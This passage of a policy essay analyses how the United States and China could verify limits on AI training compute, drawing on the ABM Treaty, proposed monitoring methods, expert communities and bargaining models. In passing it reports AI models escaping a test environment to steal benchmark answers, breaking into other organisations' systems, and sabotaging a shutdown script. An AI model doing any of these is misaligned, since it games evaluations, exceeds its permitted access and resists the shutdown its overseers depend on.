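Here *p* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, *m* is the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt that has not succeeded, and *S* is what the two states together gain from an agreement. *G* is what the arming state would gain from its new weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying to get them. The left side is what the arming state can expect to lose by being found out, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

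Suppose *p* is 0.1, *G* is 100, *k* is 2 and *S* is 20. The right side is then 8. If satellites have a 20 per cent chance of detecting an attempt, the left side is 0.28 × 20 = 5.6, so cheating is the better choice. If inspectors raise the chance to 60 per cent, the left side rises to 12.8 and complying is better. But if the inspectors also learn things that make a conflict less damaging for their own side, the two states gain less from avoiding one. If *S* falls to 10, the left side drops to 6.4 and cheating is again the better choice. The monitoring state may also be tempted to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

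Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the information against Saddam Hussein's government. The most successful limits between the world wars covered large warships, and governments could verify compliance through espionage. Most agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, including the ABM Treaty, covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

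An AI data centre contains things a government would want to protect, such as its best models, its training methods and its military work. Daley argues that AI makes them harder to protect during verification, because better analysis helps a verifier detect violations but also infer things the other side never agreed to reveal. Power metering is one possible example. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the speed of the training cycle depends on the size of the model, the hardware and how the developer divides the work between chips. Someone with a good enough program might be able to infer some of these details from a power recording. A government that hands over a recording today also has to consider what a better program could extract from it in five years.

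Daley adds that limiting what a verifier learns leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of an agreement can use that doubt to demand more access.

One reply is that the verifier doesn't need to receive the recording. Amodo proposes that the parties agree on a short list of claims to check, such as that certain chips are doing no training, and keep everything else private. A sealed device in the data centre could analyse the power supply and report only "yes" or "no". If nothing else leaves the building, nobody elsewhere can use better analysis to extract more information from the recording.

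This suits routine monitoring if both sides trust the device. The operator must be sure that it sends nothing extra, and the verifier must be sure that nobody has tampered with it. Cankaya and colleagues show that careful design can, at least in theory, reduce the trust required.

The reply is much less convincing if the device reports undeclared work. The verifier will want to know what the work was, and the operator may have to produce records, admit inspectors or let staff answer questions. Any of these could reveal the secrets that the device was meant to protect. The number of false alarms therefore matters politically as well as practically, because each one is a reason to ask for more access. A sealed device may also be hard to defend in public. In the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, the American government could point to the radar's position and direction, but with a device that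 gives only one-word answers, it would have to ask people to trust the device.

### What the ABM Treaty did not require

Some of these methods closely resemble the national technical means of 1972. Without the other side's help, a government can use satellites, infrared cameras, intercepted communications, its own informants, public records and trade statistics. With these, it can probably find most very large data centres and roughly estimate how many chips a country has. Electricity records and checks on a chip's location also work from a distance, but they need the cooperation of a utility or the chip's owner.

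All the methods that show what chips are computing require a kind of intrusion that the ABM Treaty did not. Somebody has to enter the data centre to count chips, install a meter or tap a cable, and then protect the equipment from tampering. Re-running work means sending sensitive data to a facility that the other side also trusts, and using security features means accepting chips that report how their owners use them. The American and Soviet visits to disputed radars in the 1980s and 1990s were voluntary and brief, whereas monitoring a data centre would have to continue for as long as the agreement lasted.

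Rivals sometimes accept close inspection, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1987. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that states which expect each other to cheat may take a calculated risk on intensive verification when domestic politics are uncertain. Later agreements that allowed close inspection are a better precedent than the ABM Treaty for checking declared data centres. The ABM Treaty is a precedent mainly for finding large buildings. Most large AI data centres will be legal, so finding one does little to show whether its owner is breaking an AI agreement.

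## Whether AI has an expert community that could do this work

Somebody has to design, install and run the equipment that would monitor a data centre, and both governments have to believe what those people report. During the Cold War, campaigning scientists argued for limits on missile defence, while government specialists wrote the radar rules and interpreted the photographs. The argument's fifth premise is that AI has, or could have, a comparable community. "AI experts" is too broad a category to test because it includes people who train the largest models, people who want that training stopped, and many in neither group. At least five smaller groups are plausible candidates.

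### Five candidate groups

| Group | Who belongs to it | What it produces | Chinese participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification researchers | Engineers, computer scientists and arms control specialists, many of them in the United States and Britain | Designs and early tests of methods for checking data centres | Some, including co-authors of a paper published in November 2026 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin | Joint statements on risks and how to limit them | Central from the start |
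| Authors of the International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts under Bengio, with an advisory panel that governments and international bodies nominate | Reviews of research on what AI can do, its risks and possible safeguards | Chinese advisers have taken part |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | Summaries of research for the UN's member states | Chinese members |
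| Government AI institutes | Civil servants and technical staff | Tests of advanced models, and research on safety | China has its own counterpart |

Verification researchers know the most about the task. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) has contributors from Oxford, Stanford, the Technion in Israel, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, among other places, so chip experts are working with experts on nuclear inspections. But the field is young, most of its designs have never faced a determined opponent, and its members cannot make a government adopt the methods they publish.

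The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest thing AI has to the Pugwash conferences. They began in England in 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing, in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for international research on verification. The participants have stature and contacts in both countries, but their statements of principles don't supply the working instruments, such as power meters, that verification would need.

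The International AI Safety Report reviews research and leaves policy to governments. It gives officials in different countries a common set of facts, but not facts about any particular data centre. The UN panel does similar work, with the added problem of US opposition to global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said in New Delhi in early 2026 that the Trump administration would "totally reject" such governance, the news site Common Dreams reported.

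Government institutes have the official standing that the other groups lack, and their staff can work with intelligence agencies. The United States, Britain and several other governments linked their institutes in a network in 2024, without China. Chinese organisations set up their own association the following year. In 2026 the American think tank IFP published a proposal that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity for verification together. If China's counterpart joined, official experts from the United States and China would work together on verification.

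### A joint paper on verification

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Its twelve authors are specialists in AI, law and international relations. They include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong from China, Jeffrey Ding from the United States and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh from Britain.

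They examine how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, nobody can check a promise to develop AI responsibly, but inspectors with enough access could check a claim that a certain data centre carried out no training run above 10^25 FLOP between March and June.

Shih and colleagues then discuss three approaches, which they regard as complementary:

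- **Oversight-based verification** would naturally include auditors and inspectors, who can ask questions and follow up on odd answers but may also learn secrets.
- **Proof-based verification** suggests methods such as hashes and re-running samples of declared work, which can reveal less but depend on exact records.
- **Infrastructure-based verification** suggests monitoring chips, power supplies and data centres, which could cover a great deal of computing but would often leave doubt about its purpose.

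Cheating would be harder if all three approaches were used together than if only one were, provided the three did not share a weakness. If the same company supplied the chips, the meters and the computers for re-running work, for example, one hidden flaw could undermine the whole system.

Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation to explore what the United States and China could do together on verification and what limits they would face. That history gives reason for both hope and caution. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material. The technical work was going reasonably well, but the exchange ended for political reasons after accusations of Chinese espionage.

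The methods in the paper are at different stages of development. Shih and colleagues say that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, and engagement with public authorities and industry. They also raise the question of how the two countries could do research that both would trust. Chinese engineers will not have much confidence in an American device they first see when it arrives at their data centre, however good it is.

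The paper is good evidence that American and Chinese experts can discuss verification in the same terms. It is also closer to the work a treaty would need than the 1964 Udaipur paper was. It is weaker evidence that these experts have influence, since neither government has to act on it.

### Values and beliefs about the danger

Haas's first two criteria for an epistemic community are shared values and shared beliefs about cause and effect.

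It is fairly clear that experts who work on AI safety agree that avoiding a catastrophe matters more than developing AI as fast as possible. They agree less about what to do when safety conflicts with national competition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been among the most vocal advocates of pacing AI development. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, after a White House meeting in September 2026, Amodei said "we all need to work together" to win the AI race and "win safely". Someone who wants both safety and victory might support or oppose a limit on training, depending on how close the rivals are.

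Many AI experts also share a causal belief that resembles McNamara's action-reaction phenomenon. They believe that AI systems may soon do most of the work of building better AI systems, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control, and that no company or country will slow down alone for fear that the others will overtake it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has compared the process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, describes encouraging signs that the heads of leading AI laboratories in both countries are starting to agree that safety is important.

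Other experts disagree. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work that underlies modern AI. Bengio and Hinton warn that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, and LeCun has long dismissed the idea. The scientists of the 1960s disagreed about how many missiles would survive an attack, but none doubted that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear policy. Participants noted that the consequences of using nuclear weapons are certain and comparatively well understood, while the risks of AI are uncertain and still changing.

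This disagreement is less of an obstacle to measuring training runs than to persuading governments to limit them. Nitze and Shchukin could work out a limit on radars without sharing a theory of deterrence. Likewise, an engineer who thinks AI is harmless and one who thinks it could kill everyone will get the same answer when they calculate how much computation 10,000 chips can do in 90 days. But governments are unlikely to ask for that calculation until somebody convinces them that a limit is worth having, and experts who contradict each other in public will struggle to convince them.

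Even experts who agree about the danger may disagree about compute thresholds. Someone who expects better algorithms to let developers train dangerous models with little compute within a few years may think a limit on training compute would do little except delay those models. The arms controllers had an easier case for limiting large radars, because a country could not have a nationwide missile defence without them.

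### Standards of evidence

AI researchers in different countries use much the same mathematics, publish at the same conferences and run the same tests on their models. Their ideas about verification have also begun to converge. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong argues for tests that outsiders can repeat, and for cryptographic records that show what a model did without revealing its parameters or data. An article in the American publication Lawfare proposes a similar solution for a treaty between the United States and China. One party would run an agreed program on its private data, and the other would see only the result but could confirm that the correct program had run on the correct data.

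The experts are less reliable when they have to measure how dangerous a model is. Capability tests can miss things, and a capable model can sometimes interfere with the test, a problem that analysts photographing radars did not have. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

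A limit on compute suits the AI community better than a limit on capability, because the experts agree on a unit and on how to calculate how much work a group of chips could do. They have no equally firm way to decide whether a model is too dangerous to build, even though that is what most of them care about.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The best evidence of a shared policy comes from inside the companies. In July 2026 employees of competing AI developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories, and IFP later put the number at more than 1,300. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines, a newer developer.

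They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that society might need more time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down first. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

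Nolan notes that the statement's signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told her that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause. Experts told her that a company cannot credibly slow down alone, so the laboratories want neutral, government-backed checks that would hold every company to the same rules.

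This leaves most of the difficult decisions open. The signatories did not say how fast would be too fast, what evidence should trigger a slowdown, or who would make that decision. They also did not say who would run the tools or how China would come to trust them. They did not mention a compute threshold. A limit on automated AI research might need a different kind of rule, because researchers can test many new ideas on very few chips.

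Such vagueness probably helped to attract signatures, but more than a thousand people may agree on the statement and still disagree about the first draft agreement. By 1969, the opponents of missile defence had a much more definite aim, which was to stop the deployment of a particular weapon. AI experts have a common policy enterprise in Haas's sense, but so far they are trying to create the option of a limit. They would be more like the community Adler describes if they agreed on the limit itself.

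### Advice from nuclear verification

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting described a "translation problem". Officials often do not understand AI models well enough to write precise rules, and AI developers often do not understand how governments handle nuclear weapons and crises. People with experience of nuclear verification could help. Panda (2026) and James McKeon, both nuclear policy specialists, offered advice to people working on AI verification in *Trust, but P(verify)*.

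They warn that people writing about AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks activities inside a country to make sure nobody diverts material from civilian nuclear power into weapons. Arms control verification checks whether governments are keeping their promises to each other. The distinction affects which experts an AI agreement would need. A national regulator could send its own inspectors to a company's data centre, but a foreign government would still want some way to check what those inspectors reported.

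Panda and McKeon first advise against worst-case thinking. Governments find it hard to avoid when a technology could do great harm, and fear of a surprise Soviet attack influenced American planning throughout the Cold War. A verification system has to give officials enough confidence to stop planning for every imaginable form of cheating. If the experts who design it treat any remaining doubt as failure, they will never finish, and opponents of the agreement will be able to quote them.

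They also tell AI experts to take definitions seriously, calling them "really annoying (and critical)". The ABM Treaty supports this point, since the two governments took until 1978 to agree on what counted as testing a radar "in an ABM mode". Training runs raise similar questions. A developer might stop a run just below the threshold, release the model, and resume training six months later with new data. Negotiators would have to decide whether this was one run or two and, if another model generated the new data, whether the operations used to generate it count toward the threshold.

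Another recommendation is to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. Methods take years to test and political openings may be brief, so two leaders who wanted an agreement within months would have to rely on whatever methods were ready. Shih and colleagues similarly want the two countries to prepare for more capable systems that may need more ambitious arrangements.

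Finally, Panda and McKeon advise the AI world to assemble technical advisers, and they propose an "expert verification exchange" because they think the AI and nuclear communities need to talk to each other more. AI engineers could consult people who have argued over a treaty definition or carried out an inspection, and nuclear specialists could learn where their experience does not apply. The exchange would be even more useful if Chinese experts took part, because an exchange among Americans could solve much of the translation problem without making any method more acceptable in Beijing.

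Panda and McKeon say that nuclear verification has real technical limits, but that the main obstacles to strong verification have been political. They expect the same to be true of AI, and do not claim that better experts would be enough.

### Jobs, shares and independence

The people who know most about large training runs usually work for the companies that an agreement would restrict, so outsiders have reason to question their advice. Everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* was an employee of a frontier AI company. Many employees in the industry also hold shares, and by September 2026 Anthropic had issued a prospectus for selling its shares to the public. A strict limit on training could lower the value of such shares, while a loose one might raise it if the leading companies could easily meet the limit and new competitors could not.

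Besides facing financial pressure, an expert inside a company may see a problem clearly but be unable to act on it or tell anyone who can. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident.

Many arms control scientists had built weapons. Bethe and Garwin had worked on nuclear bombs, and York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. Their experience gave them knowledge that other critics lacked and made senators more willing to listen. Their example is the usual reply to the objection that people who build a technology cannot be trusted to advise on limiting it.

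The ABM precedent is a weaker answer to the objection that AI experts have a financial stake in the technology. Bethe was a professor at Cornell when he argued against Sentinel, and his income did not depend on whether the Army bought interceptors. AI experts with a financial stake are more like an engineer who owned shares in the company that made the interceptors. Governments can reduce the problem by asking advisers to declare or sell their shares, and by hiring some of them. They could also give more weight to university researchers, though these researchers may not know how the largest training runs work.

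Soviet scientists were not independent either. Millionshchikov and Velikhov were vice-presidents of a state academy, and neither could have defied the leadership for long. They were still useful to the Americans because they understood the technical arguments and could take them to people in power. Chinese AI experts could do the same without being free to criticise their government. Official inspectors do not always need independence from the state. China's nuclear regulators belong to ministries that the Communist Party controls, but they work with the International Atomic Energy Agency on its inspections in the country.

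An expert's independence matters more when their report is the only evidence. If a Soviet scientist privately told an American that the radar near Krasnoyarsk was harmless, the American could check the claim against satellite photographs. Satellite photographs cannot show what a data centre has computed, so a verifier checking a Chinese or American engineer's account would need instruments or records that do not depend on the engineer's honesty.

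### Trade secrets and limits on contact

Secrecy also worked differently in the 1960s. The US government controlled most of the important information about missile defence, and it could give a physicist a security clearance and access to secret studies. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts this with AI, where private companies do most of the research and governments have limited influence over its direction. Much of what a verifier might want to know about training methods is therefore a trade secret, which a company might not want to share with its own government, let alone a foreign one.

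There are two good replies. First, a verifier may not need the most valuable secrets. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most leading companies in both countries probably already understand the general measurements an industry would share, so publishing them would be unlikely to change who is ahead. Second, the cryptographic approach that *Lawfare* describes would let a company answer a question without handing over its data. Like sealed monitoring devices, though, both approaches work better for routine checks than for disputes.

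Contact between American and Chinese experts faces several obstacles. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips, so Chinese researchers may be unable to test a monitoring method on the newest American hardware. Security officials in both countries have reason to suspect engineers who discuss data centres with foreigners. In September 2026 the two governments explored a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) describes these talks as taking place amid mistrust and accusations of AI theft. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns over access, security and verification could disrupt the official dialogue.

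Some of the suspicion is reasonable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how joint research might help a rival build more dangerous systems, reveal sensitive information, or let one side plant a hidden weakness, called a backdoor, in something the other side uses. The paper still finds that verification is one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. A method that both sides can inspect is more useful to each of them, and research on it need not involve either side's best models.

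The Doty group also met while each country was hunting for the other's spies, so restrictions on contact need not prevent cooperation. American export rules generally leave published research alone, and many of the methods for checking data centres are already public. Testing equipment together would be harder than sharing papers. To trust a device, Chinese engineers would have to take it apart, try to defeat it on current chips and tell their American colleagues what they found. This requires permission from both governments, which the Pugwash scientists did not need for informal conversations.

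### Outside auditors as a test case

AI experts already advise governments, and some do it well. It is less clear whether they could take measurements inside companies or judge whether a company had broken a rule. A commitment American developers made in December 2026 gives an early indication of how this might work.

The commitment follows from an accord that President Trump and representatives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. Trump published the two-page document on his social network, Truth Social. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

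1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

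The accord contained no dates. On 3 December officials met the companies, and the White House then published deadlines in a statement on its Rapid Response 47 account on X. According to the statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

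If the companies keep to this, outside experts will get a regular role in examining frontier AI developers, which is more than most academics have now. They would learn how to request evidence, recognise a misleading answer and write a finding that survives a company's objections. People with that experience are scarce, and any future agreement on AI training would need them.

However, the arrangement is a weak model for verifying a limit. The auditors will assess a company's safety controls, but nothing in the accord's four layers requires them to measure training compute or look for undeclared runs. Each company hires its own auditor, and a committee of its own board conducts the final review. Under a similar arrangement for the ABM Treaty, the Soviet Union would have hired its own inspectors and decided for itself whether its radars were legal. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House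 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges also remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline.

Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires the audits, regulators oversee the auditors, and investors can sue if the figures are false. Trump called the AI accord "morally binding" and, according to Duball, announced no means of enforcing it. He also told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. In a brief on verifying frontier AI, a United Nations advisory body warned that developers' reports on their own systems do not replace external oversight (United Nations, 2025).

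Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI almost agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This voluntary arrangement would have come closer to the ABM Treaty. A competitor has the skill to find problems and little reason to hide them. But it also has reason to exaggerate them and to look for trade secrets, so someone else would have to decide what its findings meant.

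An auditor checking a limit on training would need instruments in the data centre, a legal right to see chip records, and a duty to report to a regulator instead of the company's board. Employees of a national AI institute could do this work or supervise private auditors who did. The other government would then have to trust the institute or send its own experts. Either way, the auditor might find that a company could not account for 10 per cent of its chip time. An official would still have to decide whether to treat that as a mistake in the records or a secret training run.

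## Whether the governments share an interest in a limit

The United States and China would have to agree to a limit before anyone had to verify compliance with it. Good instruments and trained inspectors make an agreement safer to sign, but Daley warns that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. Daley considers nuclear arms control a guide to the methods of checking an AI agreement, but not to the strategic situation.

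### Parity and the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty suited two countries in roughly equal positions. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other's cities after absorbing a surprise attack, and neither had a realistic way to prevent this. Their forces differed in many details, but this mattered little because a fraction of either force was enough to destroy the other side's cities. Each government gave up a nationwide defence that it probably could not have achieved.

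The United States did have better electronics, but Laird and Packard accepted a strict treaty because they doubted that Congress would pay to exploit the lead. So a country that is ahead can still sign if it doubts that it can turn its lead into a lasting advantage. An American government has less reason to doubt this about AI, because private investors pay for most of the development and don't need the Senate's approval to continue.

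The precedent may not appeal to Beijing either. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion article in Townhall, recounts a meeting there at which the writer brought up how slowly the Americans and Soviets had moved towards cooperation on nuclear weapons after 1962, and was told that this "did not end well" for the Soviets. Chinese officials have some reason to be wary of a precedent whose weaker party later collapsed, even though arms control did not cause the collapse.

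### Why a lead in AI might last

Once a country can destroy its enemy, more missiles add little, but a lead in AI may grow because developers can use a strong model to help build a stronger one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A is six months ahead of country B when A's models become good enough to make AI research ten times as fast. If A just continues its work, it will have done five years' worth of research at the old speed by the time B reaches the same point, making its lead ten times as large.

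If A's models also gave it weapons or cyberattacks that B could not match, A might permanently stop B from catching up. A government that expects this and believes it is ahead has a strong reason to refuse a limit. Daley accepts that it would also have a strong reason to refuse monitoring, even with no limit attached. President Trump seems to hold something like this view. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes his remark that "whoever wins AI wins".

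### When a limit would hold

The table gives invented values for the country that is ahead, with higher numbers being better. If that country cheats and the other side finds out in time, the agreement collapses and both countries race.

| What the leading country believes | Both keep the limit | It cheats and nobody finds out | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would stay ahead for long | 3 | 5 | 1 |
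| It would probably win and stay ahead | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Any race could end with nobody in control of AI | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A leader that doesn't expect to stay ahead would like a limit but would also like to cheat, since 5 is more than 3. If *d* is the chance that the other side detects cheating in time, then cheating is worth

5 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 5 − 4d

which is less than 3 when *d* is above 50 per cent. Here verification decides whether the limit holds, and the ABM Treaty was roughly in this position.

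A leader that expects to win gets a payoff of 4 from an open race and only 3 from the limit, so it will refuse to sign even with perfect verification.

If the leading country thinks any race could end in disaster, it gains less from cheating than from complying, even if nobody would ever find out. Verification would still help, because each country would want to know that the other is complying.

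People who disagree about whether a limit is possible often disagree about which of these beliefs the American government holds, or ought to hold. The beliefs can also change by degrees. Suppose the 4 in the table comes from an 80 per cent chance of a lasting lead, worth 5, and a 20 per cent chance of coming second, worth nothing. If the leader's confidence falls to 50 per cent, racing is worth only 2.5 and the limit becomes attractive, provided the chance of detecting cheating is above 80 per cent. If spending and accidents in an open race also reduce the leader's payoff by 1, racing is worth 1.5, and a 57 per cent chance of detection is enough. Doubt about winning and losses from racing therefore make a limit more attractive and allow weaker verification.

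### Reasons to doubt that racing pays

Rivals have copied AI advances quickly so far. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), which opposes any AI treaty, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model in January 2025 that was good enough for many tasks and reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained it on the output of Western models. When rivals can copy advances this quickly, a lead is hard to turn into a monopoly. A country far behind in AI would also still have its nuclear weapons, so the leader would need an advantage large enough to overcome them.

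However, the evidence from copying is not decisive. It shows that a rival can stay within months of the leader while progress continues at roughly its present rate, but in the example of countries A and B, A needed a lead of only months.

Racing leads developers to skip precautions. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after some of their models had broken into other organisations' systems, but largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) treats time as the scarcest resource for people working on the control of AI, scarcer than chips, energy or money. A company or country that stops for long loses ground to its competitors.

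The think tank mainly argues that the two governments don't need to trust each other as long as they share an interest in avoiding a loss of control. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. Xi Jinping, China's president, has said that AI must always remain under human control. But the think tank also believes the party probably sees the greatest danger in an American laboratory rushing out a new model. That fear gives Beijing a stronger reason to want limits on American companies than to accept them for its own.

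American officials have given two different reasons for not slowing down. On 8 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Reliable evidence of a Chinese pause would answer that objection. Trump's reason is that the winner of the race wins everything, and if that is the real objection, the same evidence would only show the US government that it was a good time to pull further ahead.

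### A cap, a slower pace or a warning

The two governments could agree to cap the size of training runs, to slow their growth, or to warn each other of large runs. Each option would divide the gains and losses differently.

A cap on the size of training runs favours the country that is behind. Suppose the largest American run is ten times the size of the largest Chinese one. If both countries accept a cap at the current American level, China can double the size of its runs every year and catch up in a little over three years, while American runs stay the same size. A limit on growth could instead preserve the American lead. If each country may at most double its largest run every year, and both do, the American one will still be ten times as large after a decade. American officials therefore have reason to dislike a cap, and Chinese officials have reason to dislike a limit on growth. Soviet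 and American negotiators had an easier task, because equal numbers of ABM sites left neither country obviously behind.

Supporters of a slower pace have not yet said what it would consist of. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". As steps towards one, the Center for American Progress suggests that the two governments set up an emergency line and define what counts as a "genuine security threat". A working group would then discuss pacing, and both countries would publish their research on keeping AI systems under control. These steps are useful preparation, but they do not specify how fast AI development should go.

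Under reciprocal warning, Daley's rule for declared runs, a secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive companies' records, compare them with lists of chips, and ask for access when something did not match. The governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. The leading country could keep its lead and would lose only the chance to surprise its rival. It would also learn about its rival. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials see safety talks with China as a source of insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities.

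A warning agreement is the easiest of these bargains for a leader to accept, but a government that learns of a rival's enormous training run may respond by starting a bigger one, and the warning would not make either run safe. The agreement would also need nearly the same intrusive monitoring as a cap, with the same kind of risk to secrets, for a smaller benefit.

### Throttling in exchange for pacing

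In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to a slower pace if that makes its second place permanent. The United States must therefore, they say, be ready to threaten "throttling" and offer to give it up in return for an agreed slower pace. The obvious target is China's supply of computing power, since Washington already restricts sales of advanced chips.

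The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on goodwill. China will compare any deal with what it could get by racing. Suppose a slower pace is worth 1 to China and an open race, with some chance of catching up, is worth 2. China would then refuse a deal to slow down, but if throttling would cut the value of the race to 0.5, it would do better to accept. An offer to relax existing restrictions would instead make the deal worth more. Nixon similarly wanted an ABM programme partly so that he could trade it away.

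The threat works only while China needs what the United States could withhold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, points out that China began trying to make its own AI chips long before the American restrictions, and that its government has signalled it will make customers keep using chips from the Chinese company Huawei. It also criticises the Trump administration for deciding to let China have better American chips, apparently without getting anything in return. Almost a year later, on 16 November 2026, the administration tightened the restrictions again and did not publicly offer to relax them in exchange for a limit on training. Beijing could reasonably conclude that American chip policy will change whatever China does about AI.

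Throttling can push China to negotiate, but the better it works, the more confident Washington becomes that it would win a race, and the less reason it has to offer China a deal. A president would have to want the agreement enough to give up a policy that was working.

### The argument that only one side would comply

Dodge and Hochberg think the United States should refuse any such deal. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

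Their central argument is that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, which would mostly obey it, while China's Communist Party stands above the courts and could make sure Chinese developers ignored the limit. China is also behind in building the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone else down would help it even before it cheated. Even if other governments caught China cheating, they might not act. Governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars but lacked the will to respond. Meanwhile, the cheating country would keep learning about the restricted technology after the complying country had stopped.

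They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as possible, rather than seek a treaty. They cite estimates that the current supply-chain bottlenecks will become ineffective over five to ten years, and think good policy could make them last the full ten.

The point about who gains is a serious objection to a cap. The point about law is also sound, but it supports verification that doesn't rely on Chinese courts. Soviet courts would not have enforced the ABM Treaty either, but an American satellite found the radar near Krasnoyarsk years before it could have worked. Dodge and Hochberg reply that inspection is impossible with AI because the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email. Their objection holds for limits on how people use a model, but a compute threshold applies to training,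 where inspectors can at least count chips and account for their computing time.

Dodge and Hochberg's evidence about smuggling weakens the case for a treaty, but also for the policy of denial they prefer. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. If restrictions on chips are this easy to evade, both a treaty's register of chips and a policy of denial would have gaps.

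They also describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when instructed to allow the shutdown. They agree that such behaviour makes control of the technology very important. They still favour developing AI as fast as possible, which would be a strange response if they did not believe that China getting there first is the greater danger. Their argument therefore depends heavily on how large one thinks the risk of losing control is.

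Beijing is similarly suspicious of the United States. In a post in late August, the state broadcaster China Central Television demanded that Washington first prove any rules would work equally well against American companies. Many observers took the post as setting out conditions for talks.

### Private developers and other countries

The ABM Treaty bound two governments that owned the weapons, so they could stop building a missile site by giving orders to their own armed forces and contractors. An agreement on training runs would have to restrict private companies, so each government would need a law that applied to them. In Daley's version, the law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and anyone who operates a large cluster of chips to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace.

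The American government has already shown it can act quickly against a developer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department demanded that Anthropic treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and Anthropic withdrew them from public release for weeks. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress describes these steps as part of a secret licensing system that is voluntary only in name.

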